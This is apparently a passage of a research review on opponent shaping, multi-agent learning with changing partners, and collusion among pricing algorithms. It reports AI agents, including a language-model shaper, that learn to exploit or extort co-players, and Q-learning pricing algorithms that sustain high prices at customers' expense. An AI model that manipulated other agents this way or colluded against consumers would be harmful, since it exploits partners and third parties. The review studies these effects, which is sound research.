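In Chicken, if one player goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. Both get 2 if they both swerve and −5 if they both go straight. The shaper learned early in training to go straight, and its co-player learned to swerve.

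In the prisoner's dilemma, both models cooperated often at first. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep the co-player cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. When training stopped, the co-player was earning 0.10 points a round, though it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The result is therefore not an equilibrium, and the co-player might eventually have learned to defect if training had continued.

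Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, where nine out of ten pairs of naive learners had settled on hunting hares. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated only when Garcia Segura and colleagues raised its own reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. Whether it exploited or helped the other player depended on its payoffs rather than its understanding of that player.

They also checked whether the extra information alone explained the results. A naive learner that saw the counts for the current episode got no advantage in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. It appeared to gain one in Chicken, scoring 2.60 points to its co-player's 1.38, but when they changed the labels for the co-player's moves, it scored 1.00 to the co-player's 3.00. The shaper needed to see how the co-player changed between episodes.

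These experiments show that shaping is possible between language models, but they are weak evidence of how common or effective it would be outside the laboratory. They used one small model and two-choice games, without conversation. Shapers succeeded against co-players that initially cooperated about 25%, 50% and 75% of the time, but those co-players all used the same learning method.

### An update rule found by training

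Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to produce an agent's policy updates. In their method, DUOS, the policy gives the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible pairs of moves. After every 20-round match, the network takes the agent's record of the match and the agent's own payoff table as input, and outputs changes to those probabilities. It never receives the co-player's payoffs, policy or learning rule.

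To train this second network, Lee and colleagues simulated "lifetimes" of 100 matches, each starting with a random policy, and rewarded the agent for its average payoff over the lifetime. The co-player was a copy of DUOS in 40% of the initial training, a naive learner in another 40%, and a player that nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected in the rest. Six further rounds added opponents trained to exploit DUOS. This extra training cut the rule's exploitability in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144, but made no clear difference to its tournament score in the prisoner's dilemma.

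In the prisoner's dilemma tournament, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUOS played eight other methods for 50 matches each and came first with an average of 2.18 points a round. A version of LOLA that infers the co-player's policy from its moves came second with 1.96. SHAPER, a simplified relative of M-FOS, scored 1.94, M-FOS 1.91 and the naive learner 1.64. The rebuilt COALA-PG came last with 1.54. DUOS scored less than its co-player in six of its eight pairings, and much of its lead came from its games against the naive learner, where it averaged 3.96 points to the learner's 0.90. Without games against the naive learner, DUOS would average 1.93 and LOLA 1.83.

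When DUOS played the naive learner, both players cooperated in about half of the rounds at first. By the end, the naive learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%. Lee and colleagues then replayed the games with DUOS's policy frozen after the first match, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. DUOS had therefore obtained the cooperation by changing its policy over time.

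The naive learner received DUOS's exact policy after every match, but it lost because it made each update as if its co-player's policy would stay the same.

When DUOS played a copy of itself, both copies cooperated in 93% of rounds overall and in 99.8% by the end. Lee and colleagues present this as reciprocity, but the training directly encouraged cooperation by crediting each copy with the average of both payoffs. The result therefore isn't good evidence that self-interest alone would lead two such agents to cooperate.

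DUOS did less well in the Coin Game, where it came third of five. The trained rule there was nearly identical to a standard learning algorithm and showed no sign of shaping. Other published results in this field have also been hard to repeat. *LOQA* (2024) presents a method that shapes a co-player through estimates of its action values, but Lee and colleagues reproduced the published policy in only one of three runs with the paper's settings.

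### When two shapers meet

The tournaments also include matches in which both players try to shape each other. In this version of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. DUOS played Chicken and the stag hunt with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives the first-named player's average payoff, then the second's.

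| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS and naive learner | 3.88, 1.08 | 3.91, 0.98 | 3.93, 3.94 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42, 1.35 | 0.06, 0.26 | 3.97, 3.97 |
| M-FOS and DUOS | 2.00, 1.73 | 0.30, 0.11 | 3.57, 3.71 |
| LOLA and DUOS | 2.76, 2.58 | 2.54, 2.44 | 3.47, 3.56 |

M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against naive learners, which give way. When they played each other in Chicken, neither swerved, and they crashed in nearly every round. A naive learner did better against M-FOS than either SHAPER or DUOS did, because it learned to swerve, which earned it 1 point. In the stag hunt, where the players' interests are closer, two shapers playing each other did as well as a shaper paired with a naive learner.

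*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that training M-FOS against another M-FOS learner leads to reciprocity, whereas training it against naive learners usually leads to exploitation. When Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS partly against another M-FOS learner, two such learners averaged 2.99 points each in the prisoner's dilemma. Training with a mixture of partners can also lead to cooperation.

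### When the assumed learner is wrong

A shaper can be wrong about how fast its co-player learns, or whether it learns at all. If LOLA's assumed step size is too small, the correction is too weak and the agent learns to defect, while too large a step size can make learning unstable. In Willi and colleagues' experiments, LOLA mostly failed to converge in matching pennies at a high step size.

A LOLA learner plays to influence what its co-player learns, even if the co-player isn't a learner. Suppose the co-player cooperates at random in half of the rounds and never changes. Tit-for-tat earns 2.25 points a round against it, and constant defection earns 3. A LOLA learner that plays tit-for-tat therefore earns 0.75 points a round less than it could by defecting, without changing the co-player's behavior.

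A wrong assumption about how the other player learns doesn't always ruin the result, though. In Foerster and colleagues' round-robin tournament against Q-learners and other standard algorithms, LOLA had the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, even though several of those co-players didn't learn the way it assumed. Tit-for-tat gives many kinds of learner a reason to cooperate. DUOS also exploited a naive learner with a step size at least two and a half times as large as any it had faced in training.

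### Expecting change and misreading it

Opponent-aware learning corrects part of the error, because the agent no longer treats its co-player's policy as permanent. It can work out that retaliating now will change what the co-player does later. This could prevent the feud in which punishment teaches a learner to defect, provided the agent looks far enough ahead to foresee it.

LOLA accounts for the other player's learning only when it updates its own policy. Between updates it follows a fixed policy, often close to tit-for-tat, which punishes an exploratory defection just as it punishes a deliberate one. Two such players can still fall into alternating retaliation. Agents with memory across episodes, such as SHAPER and the language-model shaper, could in principle learn to tell exploration from a lasting change. The experiments measured payoffs and cooperation rates but did not test whether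 the agents attributed defections to the right cause.

The same ability also makes exploitation easier. If defection means profiting at the co-player's expense, DUOS defects against a naive learner. Refusing to learn protects a co-player from this kind of steering. Interpreting a partner's changes charitably carries a risk here. M-FOS starts by reciprocating, and the language-model shaper withdrew its cooperation in stages. A partner that explained the early stages as exploration or harmless drift would keep cooperating, which the shaper's strategy depends on.

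## Training with many and changing partners

An agent can learn to cope with a changed partner without modelling how that partner learns, if it has trained with enough different partners. Agents that train only with each other learn to work well together but often work poorly with anyone else.

### Agents that fit only their training partners

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this problem, which they call joint policy correlation. They trained a pair of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then mixed the pairs. If $\bar{D}$ is the average score of agents that trained together and $\bar{O}$ is the average score of agents from separate runs, the proportion lost by meeting a stranger is

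$$R_- = \frac{\bar{D} - \bar{O}}{\bar{D}}$$

The main test was laser tag, in which two agents move around a grid and each scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. The table gives the agents' combined scores. The last column shows the loss after a different kind of training, in which agents learned to respond to a mixture of policies.

| Game | Trained together | Strangers | Loss | Loss after training on mixtures |
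|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 6% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% | 13% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 15% |
| Gathering apples | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Reaching two destinations | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% | none |

(The losses for the middle map follow from the published averages. The paper itself gives 62.5% and 8.2%.)

The loss was negligible in the last two games, presumably because those games require little coordination. The strangers had trained for the same game under the same conditions, so they were no less skilled and no more hostile than the original partners, but they had developed different habits. If a partner's owner retrains it from scratch with the same goal, the agent may therefore see a large change in behaviour that has nothing to do with betrayal. Researchers have also rematched pricing algorithms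 from separate runs.

Lanctot and colleagues trained on mixtures by building agents in levels, starting with one that acts at random. Each agent above it learned to respond to a mixture of policies that included those from lower levels. Fictitious play is the special case that gives every earlier policy equal weight. On the largest laser-tag map, the loss was 25% with three levels, 16% with five and 15% with ten. This training sometimes lowered the scores of familiar pairs, by 17% in the game with two destinations.

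### Snapshots from different stages of training

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) suggested that agents trained together might settle on conventions too opaque for people to follow. It described its results as "a cautionary tale against relying on self-play", which means training an agent with copies of itself.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, responded with a method called fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents by self-play, changing only the random seed, and saved a snapshot of each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end of training. They then froze all 96 snapshots and trained a new agent to work well with them. The snapshots follow different conventions, such as which way to step when two players meet, because the seeds differ, and they vary in skill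 because they come from different stages of training.

They tested the method in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks earn a shared reward for delivering soup. The table shows average deliveries per game.

| Unfamiliar partner | Trained with all snapshots | Trained only with finished agents |
|---|---|---|
| Model that imitates human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
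| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The last comparison is easy for fictitious co-play, because its training pool includes untrained agents. But training with snapshots also more than doubled deliveries with the human model, which wasn't in the pool. In an online study with 114 people, teams with the fictitious co-play agent made more deliveries than teams with agents trained by three other methods, and participants preferred it as a partner.

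To an agent trained with frozen snapshots of partners, a partner that improves or gets worse resembles a switch from one familiar snapshot to another. The evidence for this is indirect because the frozen partners never learned during training. They also shared the agent's reward, so none of them could gain by defecting.

### Opponents that improve between rounds

Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, did train agents against opponents that kept improving. They saved successive versions of each opponent and trained the agent to use its experience with one version to prepare for the next. In simplified form, with a single update, the method is

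$$\phi = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta), \qquad \min_{\theta,\alpha} L_{i+1}(\phi)$$

Here $\theta$ is the agent's starting policy, $L_i$ is its expected loss against version $i$, and $\phi$ is its policy after an update of size $\alpha$. Training chooses $\theta$ and $\alpha$ so that $\phi$ works well against version $i+1$.

Simulated multi-legged robots competed in sumo matches. The opponent started at version 700 and moved up a version every round. The agent had only three episodes per round to adapt, while the opponent had trained for 90 episodes between versions. In most cases, the agent raised its win rate within about 100 episodes, while the win rates of agents using other methods often fell. This advantage depended on having little data, because with more than 50 episodes per round, an agent that simply kept training could also compete with the improving opponents.

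The opponents' improvement was fixed in advance, so it didn't depend on what the agent did. A sumo contest also involves no cooperation, so an agent can't lose anything by mistaking improvement for betrayal.

### Strangers who may defect

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces Melting Pot, a set of 21 games and about 85 test scenarios in which strangers may or may not cooperate. Agents can train in the games as much as their designers like, but only with each other. In most scenarios they then play with strangers, without further training. Sometimes the strangers are a minority, and sometimes they are the majority and the agents have to pick up local conventions. One type of stranger helps clean a shared river only when others are cleaning it.

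The researchers compared selfish agents with "prosocial" ones, which trained to maximise the group's average reward. In a version of the stag hunt, two of the prosocial types scored about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but performed closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. But in the river-cleaning game, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than chance.

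*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the emphasis on unfamiliar players, and 23 teams later entered a contest based on it. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed the entries, which were tested in 51 scenarios that the teams hadn't seen. The winner used a hand-written policy tailored to particular games, and the top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that didn't require cooperative abilities. A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle new partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports a similar outcome from a contest for language-model agents, in which some agents did well in particular scenarios but few did so across different settings and partners.

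### Identifying a partner during the game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that work out how to respond to a partner within a single game. They used a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1.

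Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed policy drawn at random. A fixed policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had. Its neural network had a memory of the whole game, so the agent could change its behaviour from round to round without changes to the network's weights, which is called in-context learning. The weights changed only between games.

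Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. A2C is a standard method that treats the partner as part of the environment. Their own method, PPI, trains a network to predict the course of the game, including the agent's own moves. It then simulates the next 15 rounds and favours moves that lead to higher payoffs:

$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto p(a \mid h)\, \exp\!\big(\beta\, \hat{Q}(h, a)\big)$$

where $p(a \mid h)$ is the predicted probability of move $a$ after history $h$, $\hat{Q}$ is the payoff estimated from the simulated rounds, and $\beta$ (0.01 in the experiments) controls how strongly that estimate changes the choice. PPI's network first trained on 200,000 games between random fixed policies.

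Learners came to cooperate with each other under both methods, in an experiment the researchers repeated with ten random seeds. Unlike LOLA, neither method explicitly models the partner's updates. Cooperation depended on the mix of partners and on the agents not knowing whom they faced. The learners ended up defecting against each other when the researchers removed the fixed policies, and also when they told each agent at the start whether its partner was a learner and, if not, what the partner's five probabilities were.

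They interpret this as evidence that agents must learn to infer their partner's policy during play. But hiding a partner's identity also lets a learner pass for a fixed player that rewards cooperation, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. In practice, agents often know who they are dealing with, and the result may not carry over to those cases.

### From extortion to cooperation

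To find out why the learners cooperated, Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages. They first trained a PPI agent only against fixed policies, and it learned to find the best response to each one within a game. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation worthwhile for the other player while keeping most of the benefit.

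For example, suppose an extortioner cooperates 80% of the time after mutual cooperation, 50% after defecting alone, 30% after its partner defects alone, and never after mutual defection. A partner that always cooperates averages 0.43 points a round, while the extortioner averages 1.29. A partner that always defects soon gets 0 points a round. An agent that adapts to maximise its own payoff will therefore cooperate, even though the split is unfair.

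The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 points a round, more than its victim but slightly less than each would have earned from full cooperation. When the researchers repeated the process with A2C, the extortioner earned about 1.25, so its victim earned at most 0.5. They suggest that the A2C victim may have been easier to exploit or that the extortioner may have found a better strategy.

They then paired two extortioners and let both keep training. Two unchanging copies of the extortioner in the example would end up defecting and earn nothing. But either copy could earn 0.43 by always cooperating, so each has a reason to become more cooperative. With PPI, cooperation rose both during games and from one weight update to the next. A2C was less stable. Its agents first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later collapsed into mutual defection.

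When agents train with the full mix of partners, games against fixed policies keep them adapting to their partners, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners. Early in training, two learners typically began a game by trying to extort each other and then became more cooperative as it went on, so opening defections didn't lead to lasting retaliation. The agents still defected often against fixed policies that didn't reciprocate, so they hadn't become unconditional cooperators.

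Weis and colleagues also proved that PPI training has at least one equilibrium if agents can randomise over their predictive models. At an equilibrium, no agent could predict the resulting play better by changing its model. The proof doesn't show that the agents will cooperate there.

### Tolerating change without accepting exploitation

An agent tolerates a partner's change of policy if its payoff and the level of cooperation do not fall much after the update. An agent that is indifferent to exploitation also keeps cooperating, but its payoff can fall sharply. In the first section's example, a constant cooperator loses nearly half its payoff when its partner learns to defect in half of all rounds. A test that measured only the agent's own cooperation rate would still give it a perfect score, because that rate stays at 100%. A good test therefore needs both harmless and exploitative changes.

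| Study | Unfamiliar or changing partners | Partners that exploit the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lanctot and colleagues | Partners from other training runs | Tested separately, in poker |
| Strouse and colleagues | New partners with varied skill | None, because the reward is shared |
| Al-Shedivat and colleagues | Opponents that improve every round | Only as defeats in a contest |
| Leibo and colleagues | Unfamiliar groups | Defectors in some scenarios |
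| Weis and colleagues | Fixed policies and adapting learners | An agent trained to extort |

In the poker test, agents trained on mixtures of policies won more against fixed opponents than agents trained with a form of fictitious play. But after longer training in the two-player game, the mixture-trained agents were easier for an ideal opponent to exploit.

Leibo et al. and Weis et al. tested both sides of the problem in games involving cooperation. Neither group retrained a partner in an established relationship and compared cooperation before and after, which would be the most direct test of whether an agent mistakes an update for betrayal.

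The extortion experiment also shows a danger for agents whose weights no longer change after deployment. Such an agent can still adapt within a game, but a partner that is still training can learn to exploit the way it adapts. The agents moved from extortion to cooperation when both kept updating their weights.

### Partners outside the training pool

A varied population can't prepare an agent for partners unlike any it has trained with. In Weis and colleagues' pool, only about one fixed policy in 10,000 comes within ten percentage points of tit-for-tat in all four of its responses. If the policies remembered two rounds instead of one, each would need 16 responses, and a random draw would come that close to any particular policy about once in $10^{16}$ attempts. Agents can generalise from partners only roughly similar to new ones, but designers can't rely on random sampling to cover every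 important strategy.

The fixed policies in that pool also never change during a game, so none of them cooperates reliably for 60 rounds and then switches to constant defection. The other learners do adapt, but an agent meets only the kinds of adaptation that its training produces.

Human behavior is also hard to cover with a set of training partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared human players in Overcooked with models trained to imitate them, and found that the models didn't reproduce the full range of human play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) uses a generative model to produce training partners and adjusts it with a small amount of human data. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games may need an unrealistically large population of partners, and that designers' biases can affect which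 ones they include. A hostile partner can look for strategies that the designers left out.

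## Punished price cuts among pricing algorithms

When two sellers both keep their prices high, they are cooperating at their customers' expense. A price cut by either one is a defection, and the price war that may follow is a punishment phase. Many sellers now let algorithms set their prices, and a learning algorithm will sometimes try a lower price to find out how profitable it is. Economists have simulated such algorithms mainly to see whether they learn to collude, but the simulations also show how one algorithm responds when another cuts its price.

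### Two learners and fifteen prices

The best-known simulation is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If each firm considered only its profit in the current period, they would charge about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.93. Each firm uses a Q-learning algorithm that picks one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 every period. The algorithm remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can face 225 situations.

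For each price in each situation the algorithm keeps a value, and after every period it updates one of these 3,375 values:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is last period's pair of prices, $a$ is the price the firm chose, $\pi$ is the profit it made, and $s'$ is the new pair of prices. The learning rate is $\alpha$, and $\delta$ is the discount factor for later profits, set at 0.95. Because the update includes the value of $s'$, a price cut that raises profit now but leads to a price war can end up with a low value. The simple learner in earlier examples used only its immediate payoff, so it couldn't account for such later effects.

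Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain, which is the share of the possible extra profit from collusion that the algorithms earned:

$$\text{profit gain} = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

All three profits are per firm, and the average covers only the periods after the algorithms have settled. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. A gain of 85% means a profit of about 0.32 a period, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under monopoly.

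The algorithms had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate. Their prices depended on $\delta$, the weight placed on future profits. When Calvano and colleagues lowered $\delta$ to 0.35, which makes a later price war a weak deterrent, the gain dropped to 16%. Algorithms without memory, which can't punish price cuts, also priced close to the competitive level.

### Learning beside a rival that explores

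In period $t$, each algorithm picks a random price with probability

$$\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$$

$\beta$ is $10^{-5}$ in the middle of the range Calvano and colleagues tested. The exploration rate is then 37% after 100,000 periods, so at least one of the two firms is choosing at random in about 60% of periods. The rate falls to 5% after 300,000 periods and to 0.02% after 850,000, the average time these sessions took to converge. A session has converged when neither algorithm's preferred price in any situation has changed for 100,000 periods. The researchers say this happens only when exploration is nearly over, because until then each algorithm is adapting to a rival that keeps acting at random.

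How often the firms explore also determines which strategies can be equilibria. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) studied a smaller version of the game in which each firm can charge only the competitive price or the monopoly price, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. With $\delta$ at 0.95, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium only if each explores in less than 52% of periods, and two win-stay lose-shift players only if each explores in less than 29%. Above both limits, the only equilibrium is for both firms to always charge the competitive price. In the simulations, pairs began to settle on each cooperative strategy only after exploration had fallen below that strategy's limit.

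Even a little exploration interrupts cooperation. If two firms each explore in 1% of periods, one of them sets a random price about every 50 periods. If each random price sets off a six-period price war, price wars would take up roughly an eighth of the time. If each firm explored in 10% of periods, the next random price would usually come before prices had recovered from the last one.

Exploration may explain why Calvano and colleagues never found a grim-trigger strategy among their algorithms. They argue that under such a strategy, exploration would sooner or later have trapped both firms in a long price war that lasted until both happened to explore their way out at the same time.

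### A price cut imposed by the experimenters

Calvano and colleagues tested how the algorithms respond to a price cut. After a pair had converged, they forced one firm to charge, for one period, the price that would maximize its profit in that period. Both firms then returned to their learned strategies. Exploration had ended by then, so the forced cut stands in for an exploratory one, without other random prices disturbing the response.

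The rival's memory holds only last period's two prices, so it must respond in the same way to an exploratory cut, a deliberate cut and a forced one, even if the other firm had kept its price steady for 100,000 periods before the cut.

Suppose both firms have been charging 1.78, one of the more common outcomes, and one of them cuts its price. The rival then lowers its own price by 13% to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the cut. The firm that made the cut prices just above its rival in that period, and both prices then climb back gradually. In most cases the episode ends within five to seven periods. The cut lowered the discounted profit of the firm that made it in more than 95% of cases, by 3% to 4% on average.

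Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts, partly because after a small cut, both firms lowered their prices even further in the next period. They reasoned that punishment would explain this further drop, since prices that were simply returning to their resting point would not move further away first.

### The same pattern without an equilibrium

den Boer and colleagues answered with a counterexample from their two-price game. Firm 1 charges the high price unless it alone charged the low price last time. Firm 2 charges the high price unless its rival alone charged the low price last time. The table shows what happens when an experimenter forces each of them in turn to cut its price. The second case isn't in their paper but follows from the same rules.

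| Period | Firm 1 forced to cut | Firm 2 forced to cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both high | Both high |
| 1 | Firm 1 low, firm 2 high | Firm 1 high, firm 2 low |
| 2 | Both low | Both high |
| 3 | Both high | Both high |

The first case has every feature of the published pattern. After firm 1 cuts its price, firm 2's price falls, both prices recover, and firm 1 loses more from the cut than it gains. But the two strategies aren't in equilibrium, because firm 2 could charge the low price in every period and firm 1 would never respond.

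The example proves that the pattern can appear without an equilibrium, but this particular flaw can't explain most of the original results. The two algorithms start out identical, so in about half of the pairs with this flaw, the firm forced to cut its price would be the unprotected one, and the cut would be profitable. Cuts were unprofitable in over 95% of cases, so pairs with this flaw can make up at most about a tenth of the total.

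den Boer and colleagues' own simulations show more directly that high prices need no punishment. About 41% of their pairs ended with two win-stay lose-shift players and 2% with two grim-trigger players. More than half ended in combinations that weren't equilibria at all, yet both firms charged the high price about three quarters of the time.

Another objection is that price rises also set off price wars, as Epivent and Lambin (2024) found in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*. A firm gains customers when a rival raises its price, so it has nothing to retaliate for. The algorithms sometimes settled on outcomes worse for them than competition, and then punished departures from those too. This would be a strange way to run a cartel, though Epivent and Lambin accept that it can be part of an equilibrium, since a rule can punish any departure from the usual prices.

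### An audit with learning switched off

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the original simulation and trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms for 2 million periods each. They then switched off learning and exploration so they could run many tests on the same pair without changing it. Forcing one algorithm to cut its price gave the familiar result. The rival's price fell in 99% of pairs, prices recovered in 98%, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%. Since the pattern was reproduced, the dispute is about how to interpret it.

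The researchers next forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 94% of pairs, the rival responded by cutting its price, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51. Prices then recovered as they had in the earlier test of a price cut.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso emphasize where prices can end up. When strategies are frozen and remember only one period, each pair of prices determines the next, so prices must eventually repeat. In 89% of the trained pairs of algorithms, all 225 starting points led to the same constant pair of prices or short cycle, so prices would return to it after any disturbance. Training did contribute something, because trained algorithms returned 99% of the time and took 5 periods on average, while algorithms with random values in their tables returned only 70% of the time and took 14.

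Calvano and colleagues had found something similar. In 92% of their sessions, prices returned from every starting point, which they took as a sign that the algorithms had learned to restart cooperation. The return of prices alone does not establish either reading. Two win-stay lose-shift players also return to cooperation from every starting point, and in the two-price game their response makes undercutting unprofitable. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful algorithms learned this strategy. The further fall after a small cut does not settle the question either, because prices can pass through low levels on their way back to a single resting point.

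A better test of deterrence is whether undercutting is profitable for a firm that plans ahead. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best strategy against each frozen algorithm, and it earned 17.5% more on average than the strategy that algorithm's partner had learned. Both algorithms were already playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The forced cut loses money partly because the firm immediately returns to its learned strategy, which takes part in the price war. A firm with a better plan can also choose the prices it sets after the cut.

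This result is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' report that about half the sessions in their main experiment reached a Nash equilibrium, with an average loss of only 0.2% from imperfect play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check tested only single departures followed by a return to the learned strategy, which would miss gains from a longer plan. Training may also matter. In five pairs trained until they met the original convergence rule, the best strategy gained 10.4%. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the 17.5% comes from stopping training too early.

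If undercutting pays, the algorithms must be keeping prices high because they haven't learned that it does. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that this can happen. In its model, Q-learners that happen to charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase never learn what undercutting would earn, and they stay at that price even though no punishment has occurred. The same process can lock in the competitive price. The proof relies on one chance sequence of prices during exploration, so it shows that lock-in is possible but not that it is common.

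### Unfamiliar rivals

The audit also paired each trained algorithm with a grim-trigger player that started at the cooperative price and would have stayed there unless undercut. Within four periods, 77% of the algorithms undercut it and set off a permanent price war. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take this to mean that the algorithms have no working model of their opponent. The result is weaker evidence about whether the original partners deterred each other. An algorithm that has settled on one pair of prices may respond to any other pair by cutting its price, and the grim-trigger player's opening price could be enough to prompt a cut. The algorithm would then be treating an unfamiliar way of cooperating as a deviation.

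Rematching experiments support the same conclusion. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithms from separate training runs, the average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. Pairs whose members had learned to charge the same price did no better. In an earlier experiment, Calvano and colleagues let the rematched algorithms keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the new partners adapted, which took less than a tenth of the original training time.

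The algorithms therefore mostly learn a convention that works between two particular partners, as the laser-tag players in the previous section did. If one firm replaced its algorithm with an equally cooperative one from another run, prices would probably collapse. This would look to the other firm like the start of a price war, even though neither firm had decided to compete harder.

An economist who concludes from the forced-cut pattern that the algorithms retaliate can make the same kind of mistake as an agent that takes exploration for betrayal. Several processes can produce the same moves, and both observers choose the explanation that would make sense if a person had made them. But the economist can intervene, by raising a price instead of cutting it or by bringing in a new partner.

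### A faster algorithm

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) does report learned punishment in the same simulated market, but with a newer method called soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks to choose from a continuous range of prices. Every observation therefore also improves its estimates for nearby prices. The algorithms needed about 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. But their average profit gain was only about 30%, less than the 40% that two firms would get by pricing at random.

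In 36% of the tests, a one-period price cut was unprofitable. In those cases, the rival punished the cut for one period and prices then gradually recovered. But Frick examined the responses only in cases where the cut was unprofitable, and a rival has usually responded in some way when a cut loses money. The share of unprofitable cuts is also a poor measure of what the algorithms had learned, because when prices are already low, a further cut can be unprofitable without any punishment. The share was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, then fell to 29% before rising to 36% at the end.

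One of Frick's sessions looks different from the audit's typical pair. Prices returned to their high level after a small deviation but settled near the competitive level after a large one, so the audit's point that prices would return whatever happened doesn't apply to these algorithms. Frick also repeated the forced cut for five consecutive periods, and 83% of the cuts that had been unprofitable remained so. This makes the result more convincing, although five identical cuts may not be the best way to undercut a rival.

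### Petrol stations and online shops

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they applied change-point detection to the whole market, looking for sudden breaks in how each station set its prices. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became available. Stations that choose to adopt software may differ from those that don't, so the researchers used adoption decisions at headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

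Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) found in their working version that margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both had adopted it. Frick puts the increase at almost a third and says it took a couple of years to develop. The pattern suggests that the two stations' pricing affected each other, because a station should have gained by adopting the software alone if it were merely better at predicting demand. Clark and Ershov, who both worked on the study, write that adoption "may have softened competition".

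The simulations give good reason for that cautious phrasing. Frick notes that the stations changed their prices about once an hour on average. At that pace, a million periods would take more than a century, so the stations' algorithms can't have learned the way Calvano and colleagues' did. Even 50,000 periods would take nearly six years. Training the software in advance might shorten this, but the rematching results suggest that a new partner would undo much of the benefit.

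Algorithms can also lower prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that firms in an online retail market cut their prices by about 17% after they started using automatic repricing tools, and that market prices fell by about 10%. Suppliers of the tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise prices to try to get competitors to do the same, and the study found that these were effective. A reset is a deliberate signal to cooperate, but the simulated Q-learners would probably have responded to it with a price war.

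### Why market prices don't reveal the mechanism

Higher margins at pairs of adopting stations are consistent with learned punishment, but also with algorithms that never learned that undercutting is profitable. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because they include only the prices the stations chose. No one forced a station to cut its price while costs and demand stayed the same, or replaced its software with a copy trained elsewhere.

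Suppose one station cuts its price, its neighbour follows, and both prices recover a few days later. The neighbour may have been punishing the cut, but it may also have been passing on the same fall in wholesale costs, still learning, or following a rule that lowers its price after any unfamiliar event. In Green and Porter's model, firms fight price wars even when they know that nobody has cheated. A threat that deterred every price cut would be even harder to detect, because there would be no punishment to observe.

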